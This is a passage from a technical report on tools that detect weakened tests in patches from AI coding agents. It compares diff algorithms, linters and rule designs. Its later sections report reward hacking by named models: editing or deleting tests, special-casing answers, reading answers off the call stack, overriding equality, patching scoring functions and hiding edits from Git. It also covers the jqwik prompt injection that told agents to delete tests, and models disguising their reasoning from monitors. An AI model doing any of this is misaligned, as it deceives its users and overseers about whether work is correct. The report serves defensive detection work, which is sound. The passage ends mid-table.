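GumTree's treatment of `ArrayList` in jEdit was redundant, and in Buck it reported a rename that didn't happen, which is a ghost change. Both errors would probably cause false alarms, which waste a reviewer's time but don't hide the weakened test.

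Spurious changes are more dangerous because they can suppress a warning. In a commit to the database CrateDB, a developer moved two methods out of a class and two others in. GumTree compared only the two versions of that file, so it paired the removed methods with the added ones and presented them as renamed. Similarly, if an agent deletes the check on the cart's total and adds one on the number of items, a tool could pair the two and report a single edited assertion. A rule that flags deleted assertions would then miss the deletion.

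A technically sound pairing can also mislead a rule. An agent might wrap the entire body of a Java test in a `try` statement that ignores assertion errors. The old method body and the new `try` body are both `Block` nodes with the same contents, so GumTree's top-down search pairs them. The edit script then moves the whole block into the new `try` statement. The assertion still has the same parent, so no operation in the script refers to it, and a rule that checks for moved assertions would miss the edit. A rule that checks everything enclosing each assertion in the new tree would find the `try`.

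Alikhanifard and Tsantalis counted 116 blocks that GumTree simple had paired despite their different roles, and they mention newly added `try` blocks as a typical cause. RefactoringMiner made no such mistakes because it pairs method bodies only with other method bodies.

RefactoringMiner has its own weakness with expected values. It uses GumTree simple to match the smaller parts within each pair of statements, and according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, this algorithm can only match text strings that are identical. If an agent changes `"19.99"` to `"20.00"` in an assertion, the diff may therefore show a deletion and an insertion rather than a clearer update. A rule for changed expected values should accept either form.

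### Accuracy on test code

Diff tools are likely to be less accurate on test code than these scores suggest. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis examined 15 commits on which RefactoringMiner did comparatively badly, and found that it can map test code inaccurately because assertions and setup code resemble one another so closely. They say all AST diff tools have this problem to some extent, and call for special matching techniques and benchmarks that measure accuracy on test changes.

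Alikhanifard and Tsantalis give an example in which there was little evidence for matching statements. A developer of Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, changed two identical assignments in a test in exactly the same way. The assertions after them were also very similar and also changed. To decide which old statement belonged to which new one, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis relied on the surrounding comments, which had stayed the same. This evidence would have been missing if the test had no comments.

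RefactoringMiner recognises one test-specific refactoring, in which a developer replaces several near-identical tests with a single test that runs on a list of inputs. This prevents the old tests from looking deleted, but a check for weakening would also have to confirm that the list contains all the old inputs. Version 3.0 did not support various other test refactorings. A separate tool, TestRefactoringMiner, detects more of them, including changes that adopt features of JUnit 5, a Java testing framework. *Test Code Refactoring Unveiled* (2023) reports that it detects refactorings with 100% precision and 92.5% recall. The tool could help a detector set aside harmless edits, but these scores don't measure how well it finds weakened tests, because weakening a test is not a refactoring.

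None of these benchmarks labels tests as weakened or not, so RefactoringMiner's 99.5% isn't the chance of catching a weakened test. A perfect mapping would show that `==` had become `>=`, but a rule would still have to recognise that the new comparison is looser. Measuring detection would require a different dataset of old and new test pairs, each labelled by whether the new test accepts programs that the old one rejected.

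### Better line diffs

Some advantages of structural diffs don't require a parser. BDiff, a tool by Lu and colleagues, starts from an ordinary Git diff and lists the possible pairings of lines and of multi-line blocks. It then chooses among them with the Kuhn-Munkres algorithm, a standard method for finding the best set of pairs. The resulting diff can show moved and copied blocks, as well as lines that a developer edited, split or merged.

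Lu and colleagues compared BDiff with five other tools on 2,997 changes to Python, Java and XML files. BDiff took 0.085 seconds on average, and its edit scripts were on average at least 28% shorter than those of the other text-based tools. Ten human raters also judged its results to be better than those of the other tools. In another experiment with known correct edits, BDiff identified 95.3% of individual edits but only 82.4% of complete edit scripts. As with the tree-based tools, accuracy on single edits overstates how often the whole diff is right. The language models in the comparison were unreliable and too slow, but they dated from 2025 or earlier.

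BDiff would help with some test edits. If an agent wraps a multi-line test in a `try` block, BDiff can report that the lines moved together and gained indentation. But it ignores single-line moves by design, because they cause too many false matches, so it would not report the move in the cart test, whose body is one line. Like any line diff, it also doesn't identify which lines are assertions, so a rule would have to determine that from the text.

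### Comparing behaviour

An edit can look harmless and still change what the code does. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer simplified a method that returned a new list. The shorter version looked equivalent but returned a fixed-size view of the original data, so code that tried to add an item to the list would crash.

SemaDiff looks for such differences by running the same tests on the program before and after a commit. A test that calls a method by its old name will not compile once the developer has renamed the method, so SemaDiff finds unchanged code that calls the changed code. It also has a language model write an additional class that calls the changed code and compiles with both versions. The model then writes tests for all this calling code, and SemaDiff runs them on each version. If any result differs, SemaDiff classifies the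 commit as changing behaviour.

Ayub and colleagues labelled 183 refactoring commits from seven Java projects by hand and found that SemaDiff classified about 76% of them correctly. Every behaviour change it reported was real, so the roughly 44 errors must have been changes that the generated tests failed to expose. A report of no change from SemaDiff is therefore much weaker evidence than a report of a change.

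For weakened tests, the method would have to be reversed, running two versions of a test against a fixed set of programs, as in mutation testing. SemaDiff's search for calling code would also find little, because normally only the test runner calls a test. The search might work better on fixtures and helper methods, because an agent can alter these without touching the tests that use them, and those unchanged tests are the calling code SemaDiff needs.

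## Turning structural changes into warnings: rules and constructed examples

A structural diff lists every change to a test file, including harmless ones. A tool that warns about weakened tests therefore needs rules for choosing which changes to report.

The simplest rule reports any change to a test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses this rule to detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. The experiment's software takes a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of two test files before and after the agent's run, and counts the run as reward hacking if either hash changes. The rule catches any edit to those files, and it makes sense where the agent's instructions forbid such edits, as they did in some conditions of the experiment. But it is too strict for ordinary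 development, because it also flags runs in which the agent edited a test file and still produced a correct answer.

### From two trees to a warning

In outline, a tool could work like this:

```
parse the old and new version of each changed Python file
ignore files whose two trees are equal

for each old test whose own code or helpers changed:
    find its counterpart in the new version
    if there is none: WARN "test removed", go to the next test

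    list the assertions in each version, including those in helpers
    pair the old assertions with the new ones
    for each old assertion:
        no partner:                         WARN "assertion removed"
        partner accepts more results:       WARN "assertion weakened"
        partner accepts different results:  REVIEW "requirement changed"

    new skip marker:                        WARN "test disabled"
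    new try block or exit that keeps an
    assertion from failing:                 WARN "assertion bypassed"

for each changed fixture:                   REVIEW, listing its tests
for each changed runner configuration:      REVIEW
for each new exit call outside the tests:   REVIEW
```

`WARN` marks a change that probably weakens the test, and `REVIEW` marks one whose effect a person has to judge. A stricter assertion produces no message.

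Since version 3.14, Python can check whether two syntax trees are equal with one call to `ast.compare`, which by default ignores line numbers and column positions. Most tests keep their names, so the tool can pair tests by name first and then search the rest of the patch for any that remain unpaired, much as RefactoringMiner does for Java methods.

The list of assertions should cover every statement that can fail the test. boa-restrictor's Python rule *Require at least one assertion per test (PBR010)* gives a reasonable starting list. The rule counts `assert` statements, calls to functions whose names start with `assert`, checks for expected exceptions or warnings, and explicit calls to `fail`.

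Pairing the assertions is harder. *Testing with Coding Agents* avoids the problem by counting an assertion as removed if its code no longer occurs in the test. Any edit then counts as one removal and one addition. That is good enough for measuring how often pull requests touch assertions, but a warning tool that worked this way would raise an alarm even when somebody made an assertion stricter. The tool could use the mapping from a structural diff instead, though a similarity threshold can leave two versions of an assertion unpaired. As a fallback, it could pair assertions that check the same expression, such as `cart.total()`.

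The tool also has to follow calls to helpers. If an agent loosens an assertion in a helper that fifty tests call, none of the fifty test functions changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* leaves out tests that a pull request changed only through a helper, and it counts a test that delegates all its checks to helpers as having no explicit oracle. Following the calls is feasible, since Hamster, the study's analysis program, already adds the assertions in a test's helpers to its model of the test.

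### When a new assertion is weaker

No tool can recognise every weaker assertion, but it can store a list of common forms:

| Old assertion | New assertion | Why the new one is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| `total == 19.99` | `total >= 19.99` | It also accepts every larger number |
| `total == 19.99` | `total is not None` | It accepts any value except `None` |
| `total == 19.99` | `total` | It accepts any value that Python treats as true |
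| `total == 19.99` | `total == 19.99 or total == 20` | It accepts a second answer |
| `pytest.raises(ValueError)` | `pytest.raises(Exception)` | Every `ValueError` is also an `Exception` |

*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, gives examples of other weak forms. Its test linter looks for weak assertions, and the examples come from real generated tests. One test runs a program with `--help` and checks only that the exit status is zero, so any program that doesn't crash will pass. Another accepts output that starts with either of two compiler names. A third puts its assertion in a `try` block that ignores every exception, including the one a failed assertion raises.

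A tool that relies on the table of forms can misclassify a change if it ignores the values. Suppose a test checks that an empty cart's total is zero, and an agent changes `assert cart.total() == 0` to `assert cart.total()`. Python treats zero as false, so the new test rejects the correct total and accepts any other number. A tool that ignores the values would match this change to the third row of the table and miss that it reverses the requirement, which is worse than weakening it.

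The table will also have gaps. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a script to classify assertions in agents' and humans' Python tests as weak or strong. The script didn't recognise 11.58% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of the humans'. The unrecognised assertions included project-specific functions, misspelled names and plain `assert` statements, which are the normal style in pytest. How strict a plain `assert` is depends on the expression after it, so the tool has to examine that expression. If it still can't classify a change, it should flag the change for review, because an unflagged change would appear safe.

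### Why ordinary linters miss these edits

A linter searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Most linters examine only the current version of a file. For example, CodeQL's *Imprecise assert* rule reports calls to `assertTrue` and `assertFalse` that lack a custom failure message, because more specific assertions produce clearer messages when they fail. The rule reports such an `assertTrue` call whether it is old or has just replaced an exact comparison.

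Removed code is a bigger problem. If an agent deletes the only assertion in `test_total`, the boa-restrictor rule reports a test with no assertions, but if the agent deletes one of two assertions, the rule reports nothing. A linter also can't tell a skip marker that developers accepted a year ago from one that an agent added to make its patch pass. The documentation of diffgate, a tool that checks changes, uses this example to argue that a file can be acceptable even when the change that produced it is not.

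Some linters can report only findings that are new since a chosen commit. Semgrep's *Findings in CI* describes such a mode, which scans the new version first, then scans the old version only for the files and rules that produced findings in the new one. In an example log from Semgrep, the first scan covers 52 files and the second only 4. This works for a newly added skip marker. But a deleted assertion leaves nothing in the new version for a rule to match, so the linter doesn't check the old version for it.

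### Two open-source tools

TestSeal and diffgate are small open-source tools from 2026 that check changes to code. They represent two different designs, and neither uses GumTree.

TestSeal works only on Python tests. It gets the complete old and new versions of each test file from Git, parses both and looks for eight kinds of change. It never imports or runs the project's code, a sensible precaution with an unreviewed patch. In its built-in demonstration, which closely resembles the cart example, an agent replaces `assert total == Decimal("19.99")` with `assert total`, and the tool reports a high-severity weakened assertion. TestSeal can also read a patch alone, but then it may not have both complete files to compare.

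diffgate reads a unified diff, the usual text format for a line diff, and searches it for patterns. It covers several languages and many risks besides weakened tests, such as passwords in source code and disabled security checks. Only five of its 33 rules are specifically about tests. The patterns are deliberately narrow, because a tool that raises too many false alarms soon gets switched off. Every new rule has to come with a test showing that it ignores the nearest legitimate code.

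The two tools overlap less than their descriptions suggest:

| Change | TestSeal | diffgate |
|---|---|---|
| Skip marker added | High severity | Error |
| Exception caught and ignored | High severity | Error |
| One assertion removed | High severity | No rule |
| Assertion replaced by a weaker one | High severity | Error if it is always true |
| Tolerance widened | High severity | No rule |
| Code under test replaced by a mock | Medium severity | No rule |
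| Stored expected output regenerated | Low severity | No rule |
| Program and its guarding test changed together | Low severity | No rule |
| More tests deleted than added | No separate rule | Warning |
| Check disabled in the automated build | No rule | Error |

The tools' designs explain most of the missing rules. To recognise a weaker assertion, a tool has to compare the old expression with the new one, which is much easier with two syntax trees than with separate lines of text. A disabled build check is usually in a configuration or shell file, which a Python parser can't read. diffgate can search these files for text such as `|| true`, which makes a failing command count as a success.

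diffgate's rule for deleted tests shows how crude a line rule can be. It compares the number of deleted tests with the number of added ones. If an agent deletes `test_total` and adds a test that a new cart is empty, the numbers match and the rule doesn't fire. Pairing tests by name would reveal that `test_total` had gone.

There is little evidence that either tool works well in practice. TestSeal labels five of its rules as high-confidence, but its documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and according to that documentation a finding can be a legitimate refactoring. Its findings are advisory by default, though users can make serious ones block a change. Anthropic's model Claude planned, wrote and tested diffgate as part of an experiment in software projects run by AI. Nobody has measured whether diffgate reduces bugs or review time, according to its documentation. Comparing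 the tools is therefore useful mainly for seeing what each design can detect.

A third small tool, unfaked, combines the two approaches. It uses Python's parser to find tests and ties many of its checks to the lines a patch added. It is meant to run whenever an agent reports that it has finished, and it took 222 milliseconds on one real project. The developer checked eight commits by hand and found no false alarms among the most serious findings, but that is far too few commits to estimate a false-alarm rate.

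Another option is to have a language model judge each edit. captain-hook's *Test Integrity* shows how to set up a reviewer that reads each test edit as soon as the agent makes it and blocks changes such as replacing an assertion with `assert True`. A model can recognise ways of weakening a test that no rule covers, but its answers can vary, whereas TestSeal always gives the same result for the same input and settings.

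### Six edits to the cart test

Six edits to the cart test from earlier show where the two kinds of rule differ. The program still has the rounding bug, so `cart.total()` returns 20.00. The line rule reports any removed line that starts with `assert` and any added line that contains a skip marker or a call to `os._exit`. The tree rule is the procedure outlined above. Both rules are simplified, and real tools of either kind can do somewhat better or worse.

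| Edit | Line rule | Tree rule | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a skip marker | Warns | Warns | Weakened |
| Add a successful exit before the assertion | Warns about `os._exit(0)` but not `return` | Warns about both | Weakened |
| Split the assertion over several lines | False alarm | No warning | Unchanged |
| Move the assertion into a helper | Depends on where the helper is | No warning if the test calls the helper | Unchanged |
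| Widen a tolerance | Warns, but would also warn if it narrowed | Warns | Weakened |
| Change a price in the fixture and the expected total | Warns about the total only | Marks both for review | Depends on the specification |

### Skip markers and early exits

Line rules do about as well as tree rules on skip markers:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
 def test_total(cart):
     assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
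```

When a patch adds a `pytest.mark.skip` decorator to a test function, the tree has a new entry in the function's list of decorators. The line diff has an added line containing `pytest.mark.skip`, which has few other uses. A tree rule has the small advantage of avoiding false alarms when the same words appear in a comment.

Both kinds of rule have trouble with renamed markers. The pytest documentation suggests defining a shared marker once, for example `minversion = pytest.mark.skipif(...)`, and writing `@minversion` above each test that needs it. A patch that uses an existing marker adds only the line `@minversion`, which doesn't contain the word "skip". A tree rule can look for the definition elsewhere in the file, but if the test imports the marker from another file, the tool must read that file too.

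A skip marker can also be legitimate, since developers often skip tests on operating systems or library versions that the program doesn't support. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, warns that changes to which tests run need to be distinguished from these compatibility checks. A tree rule can read the marker's condition and treat a test skipped only on Windows less severely than one that is always skipped. The rule should also check that the test existed before the patch. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts new skip markers as reward hacking only in such tests, because agents often write temporary tests while investigating a bug.

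An early exit is just as easy to see when the agent uses an unusual call:

```diff
+import os
 from decimal import Decimal
 ...
 def test_total(cart):
+    os._exit(0)
     assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
```

The diff adds two lines, which appear in the tree as a new import and a new call before the assertion. Few tests have a good reason to end the process with status zero, and a text search finds the call easily.

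A plain `return` in the same place also makes the test pass, but a line rule can't report every added `return` because they are so common in Python code. A tree rule can check whether the `return` belongs to the test function itself and comes before an assertion.

Neither rule would find an exit call hidden in a library that the patch doesn't touch, but a separate check on the test run helps. If the process ends early, pytest doesn't print its usual summary, so the build can require both exit status zero and a summary with the expected number of tests.

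The expected number also matters for changes to the runner configuration, where the test file may have no diff at all. pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* lists the settings that a reviewer should recognise:

- `--ignore` and `--deselect`, which leave out files or single tests, and which a project can apply permanently through the `addopts` setting
- `python_files`, `python_classes` and `python_functions`, which determine the names that pytest looks for
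- `norecursedirs`, which names folders to leave out
- `collect_ignore` in `conftest.py`, which lists files to leave out
- `__test__ = False`, which hides a class of tests

If `python_functions` changes to `["*_check"]`, for example, pytest stops collecting `test_total`. Comparing the output of `pytest --collect-only` on the old and new versions would reveal the missing test, whichever setting caused the loss. The comparison does not reveal skip markers, because pytest still collects skipped tests. The command also runs some of the project's code, so it should run in an isolated environment.

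*FrogNano* also looks for changes to `sitecustomize.py` and `.pth` files, which Python can load when it starts, and to `PYTEST_ADDOPTS`, an environment variable that adds options to every pytest command. It searches both the submitted patch and the agent's commands for these changes. A tool that reads only the patch, with either kind of rule, would miss an environment variable that the agent set in the shell.

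### Reformatted and moved assertions

Tree rules have a clear advantage when the code stays the same and its layout changes:

```diff
-    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
+    assert (
+        cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
+    )
```

The line rule reports a lost assertion, but the tree rule reports nothing because the two trees are equal. Automatic formatters routinely make such edits. According to *The uncompromising code formatter*, the widely used Python formatter Black checks its own work in a similar way, by confirming that the reformatted code's syntax tree is equivalent to the original's.

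A line rule could remove spaces, line breaks and brackets before comparing the text, which would prevent this false alarm. But punctuation can matter:

```diff
-    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
+    assert (
+        cart.total() == Decimal("19.99"),
+    )
```

The extra comma turns the expression in brackets into a tuple, a list-like value, with one element. Python treats any non-empty tuple as true, so this assertion can never fail. Recent versions of Python print a warning about this, but the test still passes. In the tree, the assertion now contains a `Tuple` node with the comparison inside it, though a person could easily mistake the edit for reformatting.

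Moving an assertion into a helper gives less predictable results:

```diff
 def test_total(cart):
+    check_total(cart)
+
+def check_total(cart):
     assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
```

Git shows three added lines and no removed ones. The assertion appears to have stayed in place, but it now belongs to a different function. The line rule correctly gives no warning, but only by luck. If the developer puts the helper in another file, the diff for the test file contains a removed assertion, and the line rule gives a false warning. Similarly, unfaked doesn't connect an assertion deleted from one file with one added in another.

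The line rule also stays silent if the test never calls the helper:

```diff
 def test_total(cart):
+    cart.total()
+
+def check_total(cart):
     assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
```

By default, pytest runs only functions whose names start with `test`, so nothing runs `check_total`, and the rounding bug goes undetected. The line diff has the same shape as before. A structural diff shows the assertion moving to a new function in both cases, so a rule that treats every moved assertion as safe would make the same mistake as the line rule. To get both cases right, the rule has to check that the test calls the function that now contains the assertion. A rule that doesn't follow calls makes the opposite error when all of a test's assertions are in a helper. According to the boa-restrictor documentation, its rule reports such a test as having no assertions.

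### Tolerances

Developers often allow a small difference between the expected number and the actual one. In pytest they use a function called `approx`:

```diff
-    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
+    assert cart.total() == pytest.approx(Decimal("19.99"), abs=Decimal("0.01"))
```

The new assertion accepts any total from 19.98 to 20.00, so the rounding program passes. With `abs=Decimal("0.005")`, that program would still fail. The edit would also weaken the test in the strict sense, but it would newly accept only programs that return fractions of a cent.

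A tree rule can calculate the tolerance from the arguments. `approx` accepts both a relative tolerance (`rel`), which is a fraction of the expected value, and an absolute one (`abs`). According to the pytest source code, the result is

tolerance = max(rel × |expected value|, abs),

where rel is 0.000001 and abs is 10⁻¹² unless the developer sets them. If the developer sets only `abs`, pytest ignores the relative part. With no extra arguments, `approx(Decimal("19.99"))` has a tolerance of about 0.00002, so no wrong total in whole cents could pass.

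The formula matters because the same added text can have different effects. Adding `abs=Decimal("0.05")` to `approx(Decimal("19.99"))` increases the tolerance from 0.00002 to 0.05. Adding it to `approx(Decimal("19.99"), rel=Decimal("0.01"))` leaves the tolerance at 0.1999, because the larger relative tolerance applies. A line rule that searches for `abs=` would report both additions.

Line rules can also miss a wider tolerance. If a formatter has put each argument on its own line, a later edit may change only the line `abs=Decimal("0.01"),`. That line doesn't contain `assert` or `approx`, so the line rule ignores it. In the tree, the number is still inside the assertion, but a tree rule can only calculate the tolerance if the numbers are in the code. If the test uses a named constant from another file, the tool has to find the constant's value or mark the change for review.

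### A price in the fixture

Neither kind of rule can decide whether this edit is acceptable:

```diff
-    c.add("book", Decimal("9.99"))
+    c.add("book", Decimal("10.00"))
     c.add("mug", Decimal("10.00"))
     return c
 
 def test_total(cart):
-    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
+    assert cart.total() == Decimal("20.00")
```

The line diff has two removed and two added lines. The tree diff has one changed constant in the fixture and another in the assertion. The tree rule can also find every test that uses the fixture, because pytest connects them by name. This is useful when the fixture and the assertion are in different files, but it doesn't determine whether the patch weakens the test.

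Suppose the shop decides to sell only at whole-number prices, and `add()` now rejects 9.99. The developer then has to change the fixture, and the new total is correct. Without that decision, the agent has removed the only price that exposed the rounding bug. Both cases have the same old tree and the same new tree, so distinguishing them requires the specification.

The same problem arises with snapshots, stored copies of a program's expected output. If an agent regenerates a snapshot, the new expected output is whatever the program currently produces. *The Verification Horizon* counts weakened assertions and changes to fixtures, snapshots and expected outputs as possible tampering. But developers have to regenerate snapshots whenever they deliberately change the output, which may be why TestSeal gives its rule for snapshot changes low severity and low confidence.

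Tools can use the rest of the patch as a clue, but they flag different patterns. unfaked warns if an expected value changes but nothing outside the tests does, since a program that behaves as before shouldn't need a new expected value. *FrogNano* similarly flags patches that change only tests when the agent was supposed to fix the program. TestSeal has a low-severity rule for the opposite case, where the program and the test that covers it change together, because the agent may have adjusted the test to fit a faulty repair. Both patterns are also common in legitimate patches, so they are weak evidence on their own.

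Running the tests can provide better evidence. unfaked has an optional check that restores the old program, runs the tests that the agent added, and reports any that still pass. The same method would work for edited tests. The old cart program fails the old test. If it passes the edited test, the edit alone was enough to turn the failure into a pass. This method needs only one known faulty program, whereas mutation testing has to create many.

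In the fixture example, the check would confirm that the rounding program passes the new test. A reviewer would then know that the edit allows rounded totals, and could ask whether the shop wants them.

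## Reported cases of AI agents changing the tests or the test run

AI developers and outside evaluators have reported cases in which an agent got a passing result without solving the task. Some agents edited or deleted the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote a program that passed them without doing what the task required, so a diff of the test files would have been empty.

### Edits to the tests themselves

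In February 2025, Anthropic reported test edits by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the model's system card, a document about its testing and safety. When the model worked on a program in tools such as Claude Code, it typically tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged the failures. If the tests kept failing, it sometimes changed them to match whatever the program returned. In the cart example, it would have changed the expected total from 19.99 to 20.00, and a diff of the test file would show that edit.

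Anthropic's tests with users did not reveal this behaviour, because it was rare and mostly occurred after many failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in transcripts from the model's training, which record the model's writing and tool use. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever scores well. It took steps to reduce the behaviour before releasing the model, but described them as partial.

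According to Anthropic, the behaviour was particularly likely when the tests had conflicting requirements. No program can pass two tests that contradict each other, so somebody has to change one. The agent's mistake in that case is to choose which one without asking, and a diff doesn't show whether it asked.

Agents have also deleted tests. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, had another model summarise them, and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read many of the summaries and some of the transcripts, and found that Mythos Preview, like earlier models, sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault. A diff of the test files also shows deleted tests if the tool starts from the list of tests in the old version.

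Using a diff to detect weakened tests assumes that the diff is complete. An earlier version of Mythos Preview once exploited a flaw to edit files without permission, then kept those edits out of Git's change history. Such cases were extremely rare, but comparing an agent's files with a copy that the agent cannot reach is still safer than relying on the repository's own records.

### Special cases in the program

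More often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not touch the tests and made the program return the values they expected. For the cart, this might look like:

```python
def total(self):
    if self.prices == [Decimal("9.99"), Decimal("10.00")]:
        return Decimal("19.99")  # special case for test_total
    return sum(round(price) for price in self.prices)
```

The cart test passes, but every other cart still gets a rounded total. A tool that reads only test files misses the new code branch, though a diff of the whole repository shows it. The edit also doesn't count as weakening under the set definition, because the test is as strict as before and would always have accepted this program.

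Anthropic advised developers who use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for three signs: unexpected changes to test files, comments that suggest special handling for a test, and excessive edits and test runs on one file. A structural diff is well suited only to detecting the first. The model often wrote comments of the second kind, but Python's standard parser discards comments, so the one in the example would appear in a line diff but not in the tree. Repeated edits and test runs appear only in a log of the agent's actions, because a diff compares only the starting and final versions of the code.

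A tree rule could instead look for constants that are new in the program and also appear in a test's assertions. It would find 19.99 in the cart example. But programs and tests share many constants for good reasons, such as error messages and tax rates, so the rule would probably raise many false alarms. Held-out tests, which the agent can't see or edit, are a more direct check, and one with different prices would fail in the cart example.

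OpenAI found similar behaviour in its own models during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes some of the models' written reasoning from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025). One excerpt discusses making a verification function always return true. Another contains a plan to report success immediately whenever the input is empty, because the tests only call the main function and check what it returns. A third discusses reading a local variable from the test.

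These excerpts are plans, and the code that followed could have differed. If a model added an early return for empty input, a diff of the repository would show it, but the edit would look innocent because programmers routinely write functions that return early when there is nothing to do. The model's reasoning shows the purpose of the edit much more clearly than the syntax tree does.

Reading a model's reasoning is useful for finding these cases, but it may not stay reliable. Rogero notes that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds reward hacking in its reasoning, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep reward hacking. A diff doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own work.

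Developers also have reason to look for reward hacking in training even when the faulty programs themselves do no harm. According to Rogero, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

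### Changes that take effect when the tests run

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the most detailed public examples. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was testing how well the models could do software development and AI research without help. Three of the examples involve OpenAI's o3, and in all three the model's code interfered with the scoring while it ran.

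In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scoring code computed the correct answer, ran the kernel, compared its result with that answer and measured the time. o3 wrote a function that searched the call stack, Python's record of the functions currently running, for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time.

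In another task, o3 returned an object that PyTorch, a library for machine learning, treated as equal to anything. The object had the expected shape and data type, so it also passed the scoring code's other checks. The same trick works on the cart test:

```python
class Total(Decimal):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If `cart.total()` returns `Total("20.00")`, then `assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")` passes. A check that the result is a `Decimal` would also pass, because `Total` is a subclass of `Decimal`. A tree rule could look for new `__eq__` methods that always return true, but it would have missed o3's version. o3 changed the comparison through `__torch_function__`, a method that lets a class control how PyTorch's functions treat it. Python has many ways to change what `==` does, and a list of patterns is unlikely to contain them all.

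The remaining example comes from a task built on programming contest problems. The scoring script called a function that ran the submitted Rust program and reported whether it was correct. o3 replaced this function in memory with one that always reported success, leaving the scoring code's files unchanged. It then submitted a trivial Rust program for every problem and got a perfect score.

A line or tree diff of the test or scoring files would show no changes in any of these cases. A diff of the whole submission would show the code, and a reviewer would have had little trouble understanding it, because o3 wrote a comment in the kernel explaining that the function returns the precomputed answer if it can find it. An automatic rule would need to cover the program as well as the tests. It could flag code that inspects the call stack or reassigns a function in a testing module, since few ordinary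 programs do either.

These methods seem to have worked because the submitted code and the scoring code ran in the same Python process, where either can read and change the other's data. Pytest suites normally have the same weakness, because the test file imports the program it checks. Running the program in a separate process and passing only its text output to the checker would prevent all three methods. That is practical for contest problems but awkward for unit tests, which call functions directly.

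o3 did not simply misunderstand what METR wanted. After o3 had planned the kernel shortcut, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently judged that its shortcuts were what the user intended.

### Cases that no diff of the patch would show

An agent can also cheat on a coding task by copying a correct patch. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an example involving its own model, Composer 2.5. The task was to fix a bug in a public project whose developers had already fixed it. The agent found their fix in the project's Git history, read it and applied it with a Git command. The patch was the same as the reference solution, so a diff would show a correct repair and unchanged tests, and only the log of the agent's commands would show that it copied the fix.

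For an ordinary user, this would be a sensible way to fix a bug. It matters in a benchmark because the score is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem. Cursor now deletes the project's history before the agent starts, restores it for scoring, and controls the agent's internet access.

Other changes may disappear before the agent submits its final patch. Rogero describes a June 2026 evaluation by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. A tool that compares only the first and last versions would miss this code if the agent removed it before the final submission, so the tool would need to compare every submission.

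Some of the changes agents make are outside the project, so a diff of the patch would not contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) investigated the hack. Agents later changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

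### The same deletion with another cause

An agent might delete tests because a tool's output includes an instruction to do so, rather than to get a passing result. In May 2026, the Java developer Ramon Batllet pointed out that version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library, printed an instruction whenever it ran. Jacobs reported in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that the instruction was to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Johannes Link, the library's developer and a critic of generative AI, had added it deliberately.

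This is a prompt injection, text that an AI model reads as data but might follow as an instruction. It can reach a coding agent because the agent's software appends the output of each command to the prompt, as Bolin described for Codex. jqwik also printed control codes that erased the line from the screen, so a person running the tests in a terminal would probably not have seen it, but it remained in the raw output that an agent reads.

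Batllet reported that Claude noticed the instruction and ignored it, but he warned that a less robust agent might obey. Link later updated the documentation to explain what the library did and state that he did not intend it for AI coding agents. Jacobs doesn't describe any project that lost its tests, so this case shows only a possible cause of deletions.

If an agent had obeyed, the diff could have looked exactly like one from an agent that deleted a failing test to get a passing run. A rule for removed tests should raise a warning in both cases, since the program has lost the tests' protection. But a developer whose agent followed the hidden line needs to replace the library, while stricter instructions or a better model might help with an agent that deletes tests it can't pass.

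A diff of the whole repository would help very little. The code for the jqwik library is normally stored outside the repository, so the diff would contain at most a new version number, and not even that if the project had upgraded earlier. The raw output of the test run is better evidence. Earlier test results might also help, because an agent whose only goal is to make the suite pass has no reason to delete tests that were already passing.

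### Why the cases do not give a rate

In published cases, agents have edited expected values, deleted tests and interfered with scoring code. These cases don't show how often this happens, partly because nobody knows how many others the searches missed.

METR used two methods to find suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it inspected runs with unusually high scores. When it found reward hacking in one of these, it read every o3 run from the same group of tasks and found many more examples, many of them failed attempts that had not earned high scores. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, many scores are pass or fail, so an unusually high score can't stand out. There, METR had another model read the transcripts and report possible cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

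METR then tried both methods on the same set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For this comparison it did not read the additional runs by hand. The confirmed cases of reward hacking were:

| | Flagged by the model | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
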